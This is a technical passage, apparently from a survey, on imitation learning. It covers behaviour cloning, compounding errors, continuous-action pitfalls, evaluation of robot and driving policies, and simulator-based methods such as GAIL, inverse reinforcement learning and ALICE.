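A student can also differ a great deal from its expert and lose little reward. The lengths of AIME answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it had distributions that overlapped by only about 70%, but the models' accuracy differed by 5.5 percentage points. Misspecification error measures the learner's failure to copy the expert, including differences that may not affect the reward.

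*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (the 2025 paper on cloning under misspecification) examines the harder problem of matching the expert's whole distribution of answers. A model trained to predict the next word can end up further from the expert than necessary if it cannot represent the expert, by a factor that grows with the length of the answer. No efficient data-only method can do substantially better in the worst case. It is still unknown whether querying the expert would help.

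### Learning what actions are worth

A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent the expert's Q-values, which are the total reward to expect after each action if the expert then takes over. Viano and colleagues show that this is enough for a learner that can query the expert, but not for one that has only recordings.

Q-values can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose a road divides around a traffic island, both sides are equally quick, and the driver chooses between them by a habit too complicated to model. A cloned policy has to reproduce the habit, but the Q-values are the same for both sides. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which irrelevant detail in the observations affects the expert's choices. Any set of policies that includes all the possible experts must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional set of value functions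 is enough.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns one time step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far to reach the next step and queries the expert for actions there. It then alternates between picking the candidate value function that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's and shifting the learner towards actions with high values under that function. The number of queries depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on how complicated the expert's policy is. However, the bound on the number of queries contains the fifth power of the horizon, so it is not a practical estimate of how many are needed.

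Suppose the driver always passes the island on the left. A learner that knows only that both sides are equally good may go right half the time, and the recordings are not enough because they don't show how to rejoin the road from there. Asking the driver once what to do on the right would provide the missing information. A cloned policy would avoid the problem by always going left, but only if its model can represent the driver's choices.

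Viano and colleagues prove that any data-only method may need demonstrations in proportion to the number of states, even with two decisions and two candidate value functions. For methods that choose actions purely from value functions, they give a pair of three-state tasks on which the gap stays at a quarter of a point or more however many demonstrations there are. The exception is when the expert is optimal and the recordings cover the states well enough, conditions they don't consider easy to satisfy in practice. Representing only the reward is not enough in general, even if the learner can query the expert, because the reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

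The researchers tested OVI on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons in each. Data-only methods received 10 expert trajectories, and methods that could query the expert received 10 rounds of advice on their own runs. They repeated everything with 50 random seeds.

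With the full 64 neurons per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI performed well even with two neurons per layer. A data-only method that also learns values generally deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger queries the expert too, so queries alone did not make up for a small network. The learner also had to use the expert's answers to learn values instead of copying actions. The tests used a simplified version of OVI that the theorem does not cover, and Viano and colleagues have not tried OVI on language models.

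### Easy, "Goldilocks" and hard problems

In 2021, Spencer and colleagues sorted imitation problems by difficulty, based on realizability and on whether the expert at least occasionally visits the states that the learner will reach. They illustrate the levels of difficulty with a drone that learns to fly through a forest.

| Level | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Access that is enough |
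|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | An expert who answers queries |

On easy problems, a sufficiently flexible model trained on enough data recovers the expert's policy, and a perfect copy visits only the states the expert would visit. Spencer and colleagues assumed unlimited data in making this argument. Foster and colleagues have since shown that behavior cloning also compares well with querying the expert when data are limited.

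On Goldilocks problems, the learner always makes some errors, but the recordings contain examples of how to recover from them. A simulator can show which of those examples matter most, and Spencer and colleagues' ALICE algorithms use this information to keep the gap proportional to T. On hard problems, the learner reaches places that the recordings do not cover, so someone has to supply the missing actions. As in the earlier cliff example, supplying them helps only if recovery is possible.

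Spencer and colleagues suspected that many real problems are at the Goldilocks level, but they did not measure how many. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time were easy. With 25 expert trajectories and 7 random seeds, simple cloning scored 500 out of 500 at balancing a pole, the same as the expert. In Walker2d it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. The largest shortfall was in Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, at 3,353 against 4,186, and scores there varied widely. Some earlier papers reported poor results for cloning, but these improved when Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiments with better optimisation and different models.

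They concluded that these benchmarks could not show whether a more sophisticated method prevents compounding errors. They asked for tests with a shared expert or a fixed set of demonstrations, a standard measure of how often the learner's actions differ from the expert's during the learner's own runs, and learners that differ from the expert in design. They proposed carefully tuned cloning and DAgger as the lower and upper reference points, instead of random behaviour and the expert.

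The same kinds of tasks were still easy five years later. At full network width, Viano and colleagues' cloned policies did well on them with only 10 demonstrations. Researchers now tend to make imitation harder by restricting the learner. Viano and colleagues shrank its network, *To Distill or Decide?* hid information from it, and Zhang and colleagues gave it an expert from another model family. These tests include the misspecification that was missing in 2021. But each team chose its own restriction and tasks, so the results are hard to compare, and a shared test was a large part of what Spencer and colleagues wanted.

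### Finding out why a cloned policy fails

Engineers can often tell which kind of problem they have by comparing three measurements: the error on the training data, the error on demonstrations held out from training, and the reward or success rate in rollouts. Rollouts need an environment, so even a project that trains only on recordings needs some supervised trials.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try first |
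|---|---|---|
| High training error | Model too small, missing inputs, poor optimisation or a variable expert | A larger model, trained for longer |
| Low training error, high held-out error | Too few demonstrations | More demonstrations |
| Low held-out error, poor rollouts | Rare but costly errors, or states missing from the recordings | Inspecting where rollouts go wrong |
| Low held-out error, good rollouts | Demonstrations are enough at this length | Longer runs and new conditions |

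How well held-out error predicts a policy's reward can depend on the loss used. In one Walker2d training run, Foster and colleagues found that the logarithmic loss on held-out data closely tracked the reward in rollouts. When they trained with squared error instead, some policies had nearly the same held-out error but earned very different rewards.

If the expert is deterministic and chooses among separate actions, the share of held-out runs in which the learner ever disagrees with the expert is more informative than the share of decisions it gets wrong. By Foster and colleagues' argument, a learner that disagrees somewhere in 2% of 1,000-step runs loses at most about 20 steps per run on average, allowing for sampling error. This test doesn't work for continuous actions such as steering angles, which also cause their own failures, covered in the section on training from recordings.

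If a larger model reduces the training error and improves rollouts, the original was probably too small. If the error does not fall, the learner may lack information that the expert used, which a larger model cannot supply. The expert may also be inconsistent. If a driver passes the island on either side with equal probability, even a perfect copy has a logarithmic loss of 0.69 at that decision, so an error that never reaches zero does not prove that the model is misspecified. Poor optimisation can also keep the error high, as the repeated benchmark experiments showed.

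**Adding data.** If the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it, doubling the number of demonstrations should roughly halve the bound on the performance gap between them. If rollouts stop improving while the gap is still large, either the model cannot represent the expert or the new demonstrations repeat the same states. Bagnell's kart-racing program used a linear model that kept failing despite more demonstrations, so a larger model would have been a sensible next test.

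If neither change helps, the states where rollouts go wrong are the best guide to what to try next. If the recorded demonstrations contain similar states, the problem is probably at the Goldilocks level and a simulator may be enough. If not, the learner needs an expert who can answer questions about those states, or new demonstrations that start from them.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests a further check for language models, which is to fine-tune the student on answers from an improved version of itself. If the student matches the improved version but not a stronger outside expert, the training procedure works and the outside expert's answers are the problem. Engineers can then try on-policy distillation, or an expert whose answers are closer to what the student can produce.

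## Training from recorded demonstrations only

Engineers who train a policy only from recorded demonstrations first decide what to record, then collect the demonstrations, fit the policy, pick one of the versions saved during training, and test it. The running example in this section comes from *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), in which a cheap robot arm picks up a green ball from among red ones and drops it in a basket. Cowling compared four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, using 930 rollouts on the real arm.

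### Choosing what to record and collecting it

The first choice is whether to record more demonstrations of the same situations or to cover more situations. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot data, that more data may help little if the trajectories are repetitive or the collection conditions biased. More demonstrations did help Cowling's arm. A policy called ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100, probably in part because the extra demonstrations covered the board more densely. In a typical test, the ball lay 25 mm from the nearest ball position in the training data with 12 demonstrations, and 5 mm away with 200.

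Adding demonstrations reduced error much more than training longer did. With 12 demonstrations, training for ten times as many steps reduced the error on held-out demonstrations by at most 4%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 reduced it by 31% to 40%.

Experts make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. Ye and colleagues list failure and recovery data among the kinds that robot datasets still lack. One remedy is to start some demonstrations from bad positions, for example with a car half on the grass, and have the expert steer back to the line. The recording should begin only once the car is on the grass, or the learner will also copy the steering that took it there.

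Noise injection produces recoveries more systematically. The expert drives while a program adds small random changes to each command. If the expert steers to 10° and the program adds 3°, the car steers at 13° but the recording keeps 10°. When the car drifts off its line, the expert corrects it, and the recording includes the correction. The learner never drives, so this is still training from recorded demonstrations only.

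The best-known method for adding noise during demonstrations is DART (Laskey et al., 2017). It shapes the noise to resemble the errors of a partly trained policy, so the expert has to provide data in several rounds. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found that plain noise of a fixed size, added in a single round, can work just as well. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, plain noise roughly matched both DART and DAgger, even though DAgger also queries the expert.

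The recording must keep the action the expert intended. When the researchers trained on the noisy actions instead, performance collapsed. They also advise leaving some demonstrations free of noise, because a learner that sees only disturbed runs has too few examples of the expert's normal path. For an even mix of clean and noisy runs, they proved that the learner's squared deviation from the expert's path is at most of the order of

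(T/σ²) × the squared error on the recordings,

where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise therefore lowers the bound, up to a limit that depends on how smoothly the system and the expert respond to changes. The proof also assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues warn that random noise may not suit highly dexterous robots, and adding it to the steering of a car in traffic would be dangerous.

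### How much history to give the policy

A single camera frame does not show speed, so engineers often add earlier frames or the policy's previous action to its inputs. This can cause the failure described earlier, in which a car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking. If a driver switches between braking and not braking in 1% of decisions, a policy that always repeats the previous action will agree with the driver 99% of the time on held-out recordings, but it will never start to brake on the road.

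Researchers disagree about what to call this failure. De Haan and colleagues (2019) called it causal confusion, meaning that the policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. They considered it a telltale sign of causal confusion when extra information makes a policy perform worse after conditions change.

Spencer and colleagues replied that those experiments involved no statistical confounding, because the learner could observe the earlier states and actions. With unlimited data covering every combination of situation and previous action, ordinary cloning would learn the right rule. They attributed the failure to limited data or a limited model, and classed it as a form of covariate shift. They agreed that a cause the learner cannot observe would mislead it however much data it had.

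Spencer and colleagues' account fits the cases where the learner observes everything relevant, but no real driving log covers every combination of situation and previous action. The dispute matters mainly because it leads to different remedies. De Haan and colleagues try to identify the inputs that the policy should ignore, which requires further help from the expert. Spencer and colleagues keep the inputs and use a simulator to correct for the shift. Engineers who have neither an expert to ask nor a simulator can train one policy with history and one without, then compare them in rollouts. If the policy with history has the lower held-out error but drives worse, it is probably repeating its own previous actions.

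A similar fault can keep a robot from starting to move. In Cowling's original recordings, the arm rests for a moment before the demonstrator moves it, so being at rest predicts staying at rest. One of the four policies, Diffusion Policy, did not move the arm in 96% of its rollouts. Cowling then cut the idle frames from the training data, and successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Part of the problem was that the test room was darker than the room in the recordings. The policies trained on the original recordings started moving the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

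### Choosing the loss and the form of the output

When actions are separate options, such as words or moves in a game, the loss is usually logarithmic. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the simplest loss is the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. Squared difference works badly if the expert has several good options. If a driver passes a traffic island on either side equally often, the angle with the smallest squared error is the average of a left and a right turn, which points at the island.

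One solution is to divide the range of angles into bins and predict a probability for each bin, so that the logarithmic loss applies again. Another is a *diffusion policy*. During training, a program adds random noise to the recorded actions and a network learns to remove it. In use, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages until an action remains. Depending on the starting noise, the result is a left or right turn, and seldom the average of the two.

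Engineers also choose how many actions the policy predicts at once. With *action chunking*, it predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before using a new observation. ACT carried out 100 actions at a time on Cowling's arm, or about three seconds of movement at the recording rate, while Diffusion Policy carried out 24. The drawback is that the policy cannot react to anything unexpected during a chunk.

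*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) cites a study, OpenVLA-OFT, in which chunking, continuous actions and a loss based on absolute error together improved the success of a large robot policy. This combined result doesn't show how much chunking contributed, but there is a theoretical reason to expect it to help, based on how small errors grow when actions are continuous.

### Why continuous actions are harder to copy

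Foster and colleagues' favourable results for cloning rely on the learner often matching the expert exactly throughout a run. When the actions are steering angles, the learner is slightly off at nearly every step, so their argument no longer gives a useful bound.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look safe. Their systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a push fades exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learned policy is "simple", which means that it uses only the present state, its average action changes smoothly from state to state, and any randomness is the same in every state. For some of these tasks, the error when a simple policy runs is at least of the order of

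min{1.05^T × ε, c},

where ε is an error that a suitable method can achieve on the expert's states and c depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 200 steps, 1.05^T is about 17,000. The result covers every way of training a simple policy from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

The proof uses two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the learner controls both. With rounded numbers from one version of the construction, x changes as follows:

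System A: next x = 1.25x + 0.375y + action

System B: next x = −0.94x + 0.375y + action

Both systems are stable if nobody acts. System A is stable because x also affects y, which then pulls x back. In the relevant recordings, the expert keeps x at zero throughout with the action −0.375y, which cancels the effect of y on x. The expert does the same in both systems, so the recordings look identical.

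A learner that copies this action still needs a response to x itself. Near zero, any smooth response is roughly a multiple of x, say ax, which gives

System A: next x = (1.25 + a)x

System B: next x = (a − 0.94)x.

An error in x shrinks only if the factor multiplying it is between −1 and 1. System A therefore needs an a between −2.25 and −0.25, and system B needs one between −0.06 and 1.94, so no value works for both. The best compromise, about −0.16, makes the error grow by about 9% a step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 77 steps.

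The first error comes from a separate part of the task, where the learner can only approximate the expert's action, which leaves x slightly off zero. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would fail to copy the expert in the recorded states. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could choose a value of a that suits the system it is in.

The situation is worse if the system can be unstable without control, like a pole balanced on a cart. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can grow as 2^T over T steps for every method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs, even if the learned policy is random, changes abruptly or depends on earlier steps. The proof requires the state to have enough dimensions, and some policies avoid this growth in one dimension.

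### How chunking, diffusion and wider data help

A policy that uses action chunking predicts a sequence of actions and carries out the whole sequence before responding to the state again. In a stable system, errors fade during a chunk instead of growing through the policy's own miscorrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the squared error in rollouts is at most a constant times the squared error on the recordings, however long the rollout. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action doesn't give the same protection.

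For chunking to reduce compounding errors, the system must also be stable without the policy's corrections. Robot arms often meet this condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

Diffusion policies may help because their randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which the next error equals the current error times either ρ or −ρ, plus the action. The learner does not know which sign is correct. If a policy guesses the sign at random, each guess has a 50% chance of removing the error, which then stays at zero. After ten guesses, only about one run in a thousand still has an error, though that error may be large. Simchowitz and colleagues do not show that trained diffusion policies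 work this way.

If some demonstrations include states where x is not zero, the learner can see how the expert responds and no longer has to guess which system it is in. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when the expert's states are spread out enough, the bound on cloning's error grows only in proportion to the horizon. Noise injection is one way to spread out the states, and it can help even in unstable systems because the 2^T result applies only to recordings of an expert acting without added noise.

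The researchers also simulated the stable construction, with 8,192 training trajectories and rollouts of up to 32 steps. As an ordinary cloned policy trained, its error on held-out data fell but its error in rollouts rose. A diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. However, random actions beat every learned policy over the longer rollouts, because the system settles by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be difficult, so the experiment confirms how the failure works but doesn't show how common it is in real robots.

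Dividing actions into bins does not automatically restore the guarantees for discrete actions. Rounding a steering angle to the nearest bin leaves an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the performance lost to this rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change gradually between nearby states. A gradual change in the action itself, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' examples, is not enough. Cao and Xie also found that bins of limited width are safer than groupings learned from the data, which can make the policy change abruptly even when their average rounding error is small. Language models avoid the rounding problem because their tokens are already discrete.

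### Choosing a version and testing it

Training usually produces several saved versions of a policy, called *checkpoints*. In ordinary supervised learning, engineers keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. Cowling found that this would have been a mistake for Diffusion Policy and for SmolVLA, a small pretrained robot policy trained in a similar way. Their held-out loss was lowest at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to five-fold, while their actions stayed about as accurate or improved. The error in the actions was up to 41% higher at that first checkpoint than at the end of training.

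This happens because the loss measures how well the network removes noise at every stage, not how accurate the final action is. Comparing the policy's final actions with the expert's on held-out observations is a better check, but still only a guide to when to stop training. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the arm, so the study did not test whether success rises as action error falls within a training run. In robomimic, an earlier study that Cowling cites, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best one.

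*Open-loop* evaluation compares a policy's actions with recorded ones, and *closed-loop* evaluation tests the policy in rollouts. Cowling used rank correlations to measure how the two are related. A value of −1 would mean that lower held-out error always went with higher success, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Policy | Correlation across all final checkpoints | Correlation among those with equal numbers of demonstrations | Rollouts in which the arm never started |
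|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle frames removed | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | −0.23 | −0.16 | 96% |

The correlations in the first column mostly reflect the number of demonstrations, since more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. None of the correlations in the second column is statistically distinguishable from zero. When different kinds of policy were compared at 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This reversal arose partly because Cowling measured error over different numbers of steps for different policies.

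SmolVLA and π0.5, a larger pretrained policy, allow a fairer comparison because both carry out 50 actions at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which the arm never started moving. When it did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot detect this failure, because the demonstrator always moved the arm. The study covers one task on one arm, so the size of these effects may differ on other robots.

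Driving researchers have found a similar mismatch. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for seven driving systems. The open-loop error is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, and the closed-loop score measures how well a system completes routes in a simulator. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, 0.73, but a closed-loop score of only 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the best closed-loop score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two measures, although the scores it lists give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

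A better-designed open-loop score can help predict closed-loop driving. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a four-second plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Across eight systems, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores, and higher is better on both. However, SafeDrive, a very cautious system, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly. The sample is small, and the results come from different teams.

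The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists reasons for the mismatch besides the difference in states. Open-loop tests often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the recorded driver chose a different one, and they usually leave out other road users' reactions. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking.

The final test therefore has to include rollouts, under conditions as close as possible to actual use. Cowling estimates that a success rate from ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so detecting small differences between policies takes many more. Cowling also recommends separately reporting how often the robot starts and how often it succeeds once it has started.

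### Success rates of a large cloned policy

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers train it mainly by cloning, and other teams then adapt it to their own robots with further demonstrations. Cowling's arm succeeded in 40% of rollouts after π0.5 had trained on 12 local demonstrations, and in 73% after 200. In *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), it averaged 65.0% over four tasks on real robots, compared with 22.8% for Diffusion Policy. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), it averaged about 61% over four other tasks.

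These averages come from different robots and tasks, but in each case at least a quarter of attempts failed. Further training after cloning can help considerably. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, the researchers' own cloned policy succeeded in 43.4% of attempts, and reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned model of the world raised this to 75.1%.

General-purpose AI models now also compete with specialised cloned policies. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), such a model commanded the robot directly and adjusted its actions as the task unfolded. Without any demonstrations of the tasks, it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 49.2% for a leading vision-language-action model. On real robots, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials.

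## Training with a simulator but without a reward

A simulator lets the learner observe where its own actions lead during training, whereas engineers who train a policy only on recordings find this out when they test it. The learner drives in the simulator, observes the states it reaches, and changes its policy until its trajectories resemble the expert's. It gets neither a reward nor the expert's advice, so it has to find the right actions by trial and error.

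With a simulator, the imitation gap grows only in proportion to the horizon, T, if the mismatch per step stays fixed, but training requires a search that can take an enormous number of simulated runs.

### Kinds of simulator access

The weakest kind of simulator access lets the learner run the task only from its usual starting point. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, call this "trace" access. Practice on a real track usually gives this kind of access.

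Many simulators also allow resets to any state, so the learner can practise a hard part of the task without first learning to reach it.

The strongest kind of access is a known transition model, which gives the exact probability of every next state. A learner can use it to calculate how often a policy would visit each state without running that policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe STILE, which uses these calculations to compare every pair of available policies and picks the one whose states and actions are closest to the expert's. STILE uses demonstrations very efficiently, even when none of those policies matches the expert's, but it can require a lot of computation, since choosing among a million policies would take about 500 billion comparisons.

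### Learning from a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, borrowed an idea from image generation, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In their method, GAIL, the policy produces runs of the task. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability, D, that the pair came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

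1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs a reward based on D, such as −log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on this reward, then return to step 1.

Suppose the car turns into a bend late nine times as often as the driver does. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of pairs from both, its best estimate of D for a late turn is 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.11. An action that both take equally often has a D of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The policy therefore shifts towards the driver's actions. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward over the whole run, so the car also learns to avoid earlier actions that lead to a late turn. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the car's pairs from the driver's, D is 0.5 everywhere.

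Each round uses a limited number of noisy runs, so a large update could make the policy worse. Ho and Ermon therefore used TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one step. They reported that GAIL beat cloning and other methods by a wide margin on simulated control tasks. That comparison probably overstates GAIL's advantage, because Spencer and colleagues later got better results from cloning than Ho and Ermon had reported.

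AdRIL, which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the discriminator network with a formula. In its simplest version, the learner gets a reward of 1 for matching a recorded state and action, a small penalty for repeating its own earlier runs where they differ from the expert's, and zero elsewhere. The penalty on each earlier run shrinks as rounds accumulate. An older method, SQIL, works similarly but never updates its reward, and its performance collapsed in some of the 2021 tests. AdRIL's did not, and it outperformed GAIL on every task tested. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AdRIL needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning, though cloning also reached the best performance with enough data.

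### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and lane position. The learner doesn't need to find the true weights if it can match the expert's average for every feature. With weights w of total length at most 1, and average features f_E for the expert and f_π for the learner,

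largest possible gap = max over w of w · (f_E − f_π) = ‖f_E − f_π‖.

For example, suppose the driver spends 60% of the time in the middle lane and keeps a safe distance 90% of the time, while the learner manages 30% and 50%. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the gap is at most 0.5 per step whatever the weights. If both differences fall to zero, so does the gap. But if the driver also gives cyclists extra room and the list has no feature for that, the learner may not do the same even if it matches the averages.

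Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy equally good. *Maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by favouring randomness where the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one action. Ho and Ermon write it with a cost c, the opposite of a reward, and a measure of the policy's randomness, H(π):

maximise over c: [min over π of (average cost of π − H(π))] − average cost of the expert.

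The inner part finds the best policy for a given cost function, with a bonus for randomness. The outer part looks for a cost function under which the expert does as well as possible relative to that policy. Because of the bonus, the policy uses both sides of a traffic island if they are equally good under the learned cost function.

Traditionally, every change to the cost requires solving another reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon proved that if the cost can be any function, learning a cost and then a policy from it produces a policy whose states and actions have exactly the same frequencies as the expert's. GAIL therefore skips the intermediate cost and tries to match these frequencies directly. As the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, GAIL does not recover a reward function. That can be a disadvantage if engineers want to move the learner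 to a new track, because a reward for smooth, fast driving can still apply where the old steering actions do not.

### Reweighting and replaying the demonstrations

Spencer and colleagues use the simulator in a simpler way. Their ALICE algorithms run the current policy to find out which states it visits, then train it again on the recorded expert actions, giving more weight to states that the learner visits more often than the expert does. In the basic version, the weight of a recorded state is

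the learner's frequency in that state ÷ the expert's frequency in that state.

If the driver has two wheels on the grass in 1% of recorded images and the learner has two wheels on the grass 5% of the time, each of those images counts five times as much in training. A model too small to copy everything then uses more of its capacity for getting off the grass. Retraining changes where the learner goes, so ALICE repeats the process and combines the losses from all rounds.

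This is still supervised learning, so ALICE avoids the search that GAIL needs. Its bound on the imitation gap is μT(ε + γ), where μ is the task's recoverability, ε is the weighted error in copying actions and γ is the error in estimating the weights. Inaccurate weights can be very large, so Spencer and colleagues often raise them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10. If the driver never went on the grass, there are no images of it to reweight and ALICE cannot help. Another version tries to make the learner's next states resemble the expert's, but its guarantee holds only if the learner can get back on course in a single step.

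The case for ALICE rests mainly on theory, because the standard benchmarks were so easy for cloning that they left ALICE little to improve.

Methods that match frequencies have a different weakness, which is that they can copy coincidences in a small set of demonstrations. Suppose an expert always gives a drone the same command, after which the wind carries it over open ground or among trees with equal probability. If 55 of 100 demonstrations end up among the trees, a learner trying to match this figure may steer towards them. In a task of 1,000 steps where the drone stays wherever it ends up, and only open ground earns a reward, the learner would lose the reward from about 50 steps on average. A cloned policy would avoid this loss by giving the expert's command. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in a task of T steps, the loss from such coincidences can shrink as slowly as T/√N with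 N demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many.

Their remedy, *replay estimation*, first clones a policy from half of the demonstrations and runs it many times in the simulator. Thousands of replayed flights average out the effect of the wind, so the estimate of how often the drone should be among the trees moves back towards 50%. In unfamiliar states, where the clone is unreliable, the estimate uses the other half of the demonstrations. An adversarial method like GAIL then trains the learner to match this combined estimate.

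A replayed run is useful only as long as the clone has acted as the expert would from the start, so its weight at each step is the product of the clone's reliability at every step so far. A reliability of 0.9 at each of ten steps gives a weight of about 0.35. The researchers estimated reliability by training several clones and measuring how much their actions differed. They averaged these differences over time instead of multiplying, which was numerically more stable.

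For tasks with finitely many states and a deterministic expert, replay estimation achieves the T^(3/2)/N rate that Rajaraman and colleagues first obtained with known dynamics. It also extends to larger tasks and needs only ordinary simulator runs that begin at the task's start. On simulated walking and hopping with added noise, it improved on plain frequency matching.

### The cost of the search

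Methods such as GAIL have to find good actions by reinforcement learning, which can be far harder than copying them. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a different branch. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible trajectories. If the learner instead starts each step in the expert's state and only chooses the next action, it has 4 × 20 = 80 options in total. Ten more steps multiply the first number by about a million but raise the second only to 120.

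Even with a learned reward, the learner may have to search exhaustively. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tree in which the reward function correctly rewards the expert's endpoint but also rewards a random wrong one, which the learner may have to search the whole tree to find. That search is unnecessary because the learner only has to do as well as the expert, so it can ignore policies that visit very different states.

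**Starting from the expert's states.** Swamy and colleagues (2023) proved that the number of interactions traditional inverse reinforcement learning needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. They avoid this by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step, where it places the learner in the expert's states and trains it to choose an action. It then moves back one step, tries actions, and lets the policies already learned for later steps finish the run. The number of interactions it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon.

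Practising through to the end of a run also shows the learner which mistakes matter. Suppose a road has two good lanes and a ditch on the right, and the expert always stays in the lane beside the ditch. The learner's policy for the second step swerves one lane to the right 10% of the time, and its later policies go straight. A clone copies the expert at the first step, so a swerve puts it in the ditch, and it loses about 100 of 1,000 steps on average. A learner that tries both lanes in the simulator learns to move left first, so that a swerve leaves it on the road.

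A policy that always practises from the expert's states may do badly after an early mistake takes it away from them, and in the worst case its gap to the expert again grows as T². Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes expert resets with ordinary runs. They tested it with 25 demonstrations on simulated walking tasks and mazes. Because cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, they made these harder by randomly replacing some of the policy's actions. FILTER learned faster than the same method without resets on four of the five tasks. An even mix worked best for walking, while resetting every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

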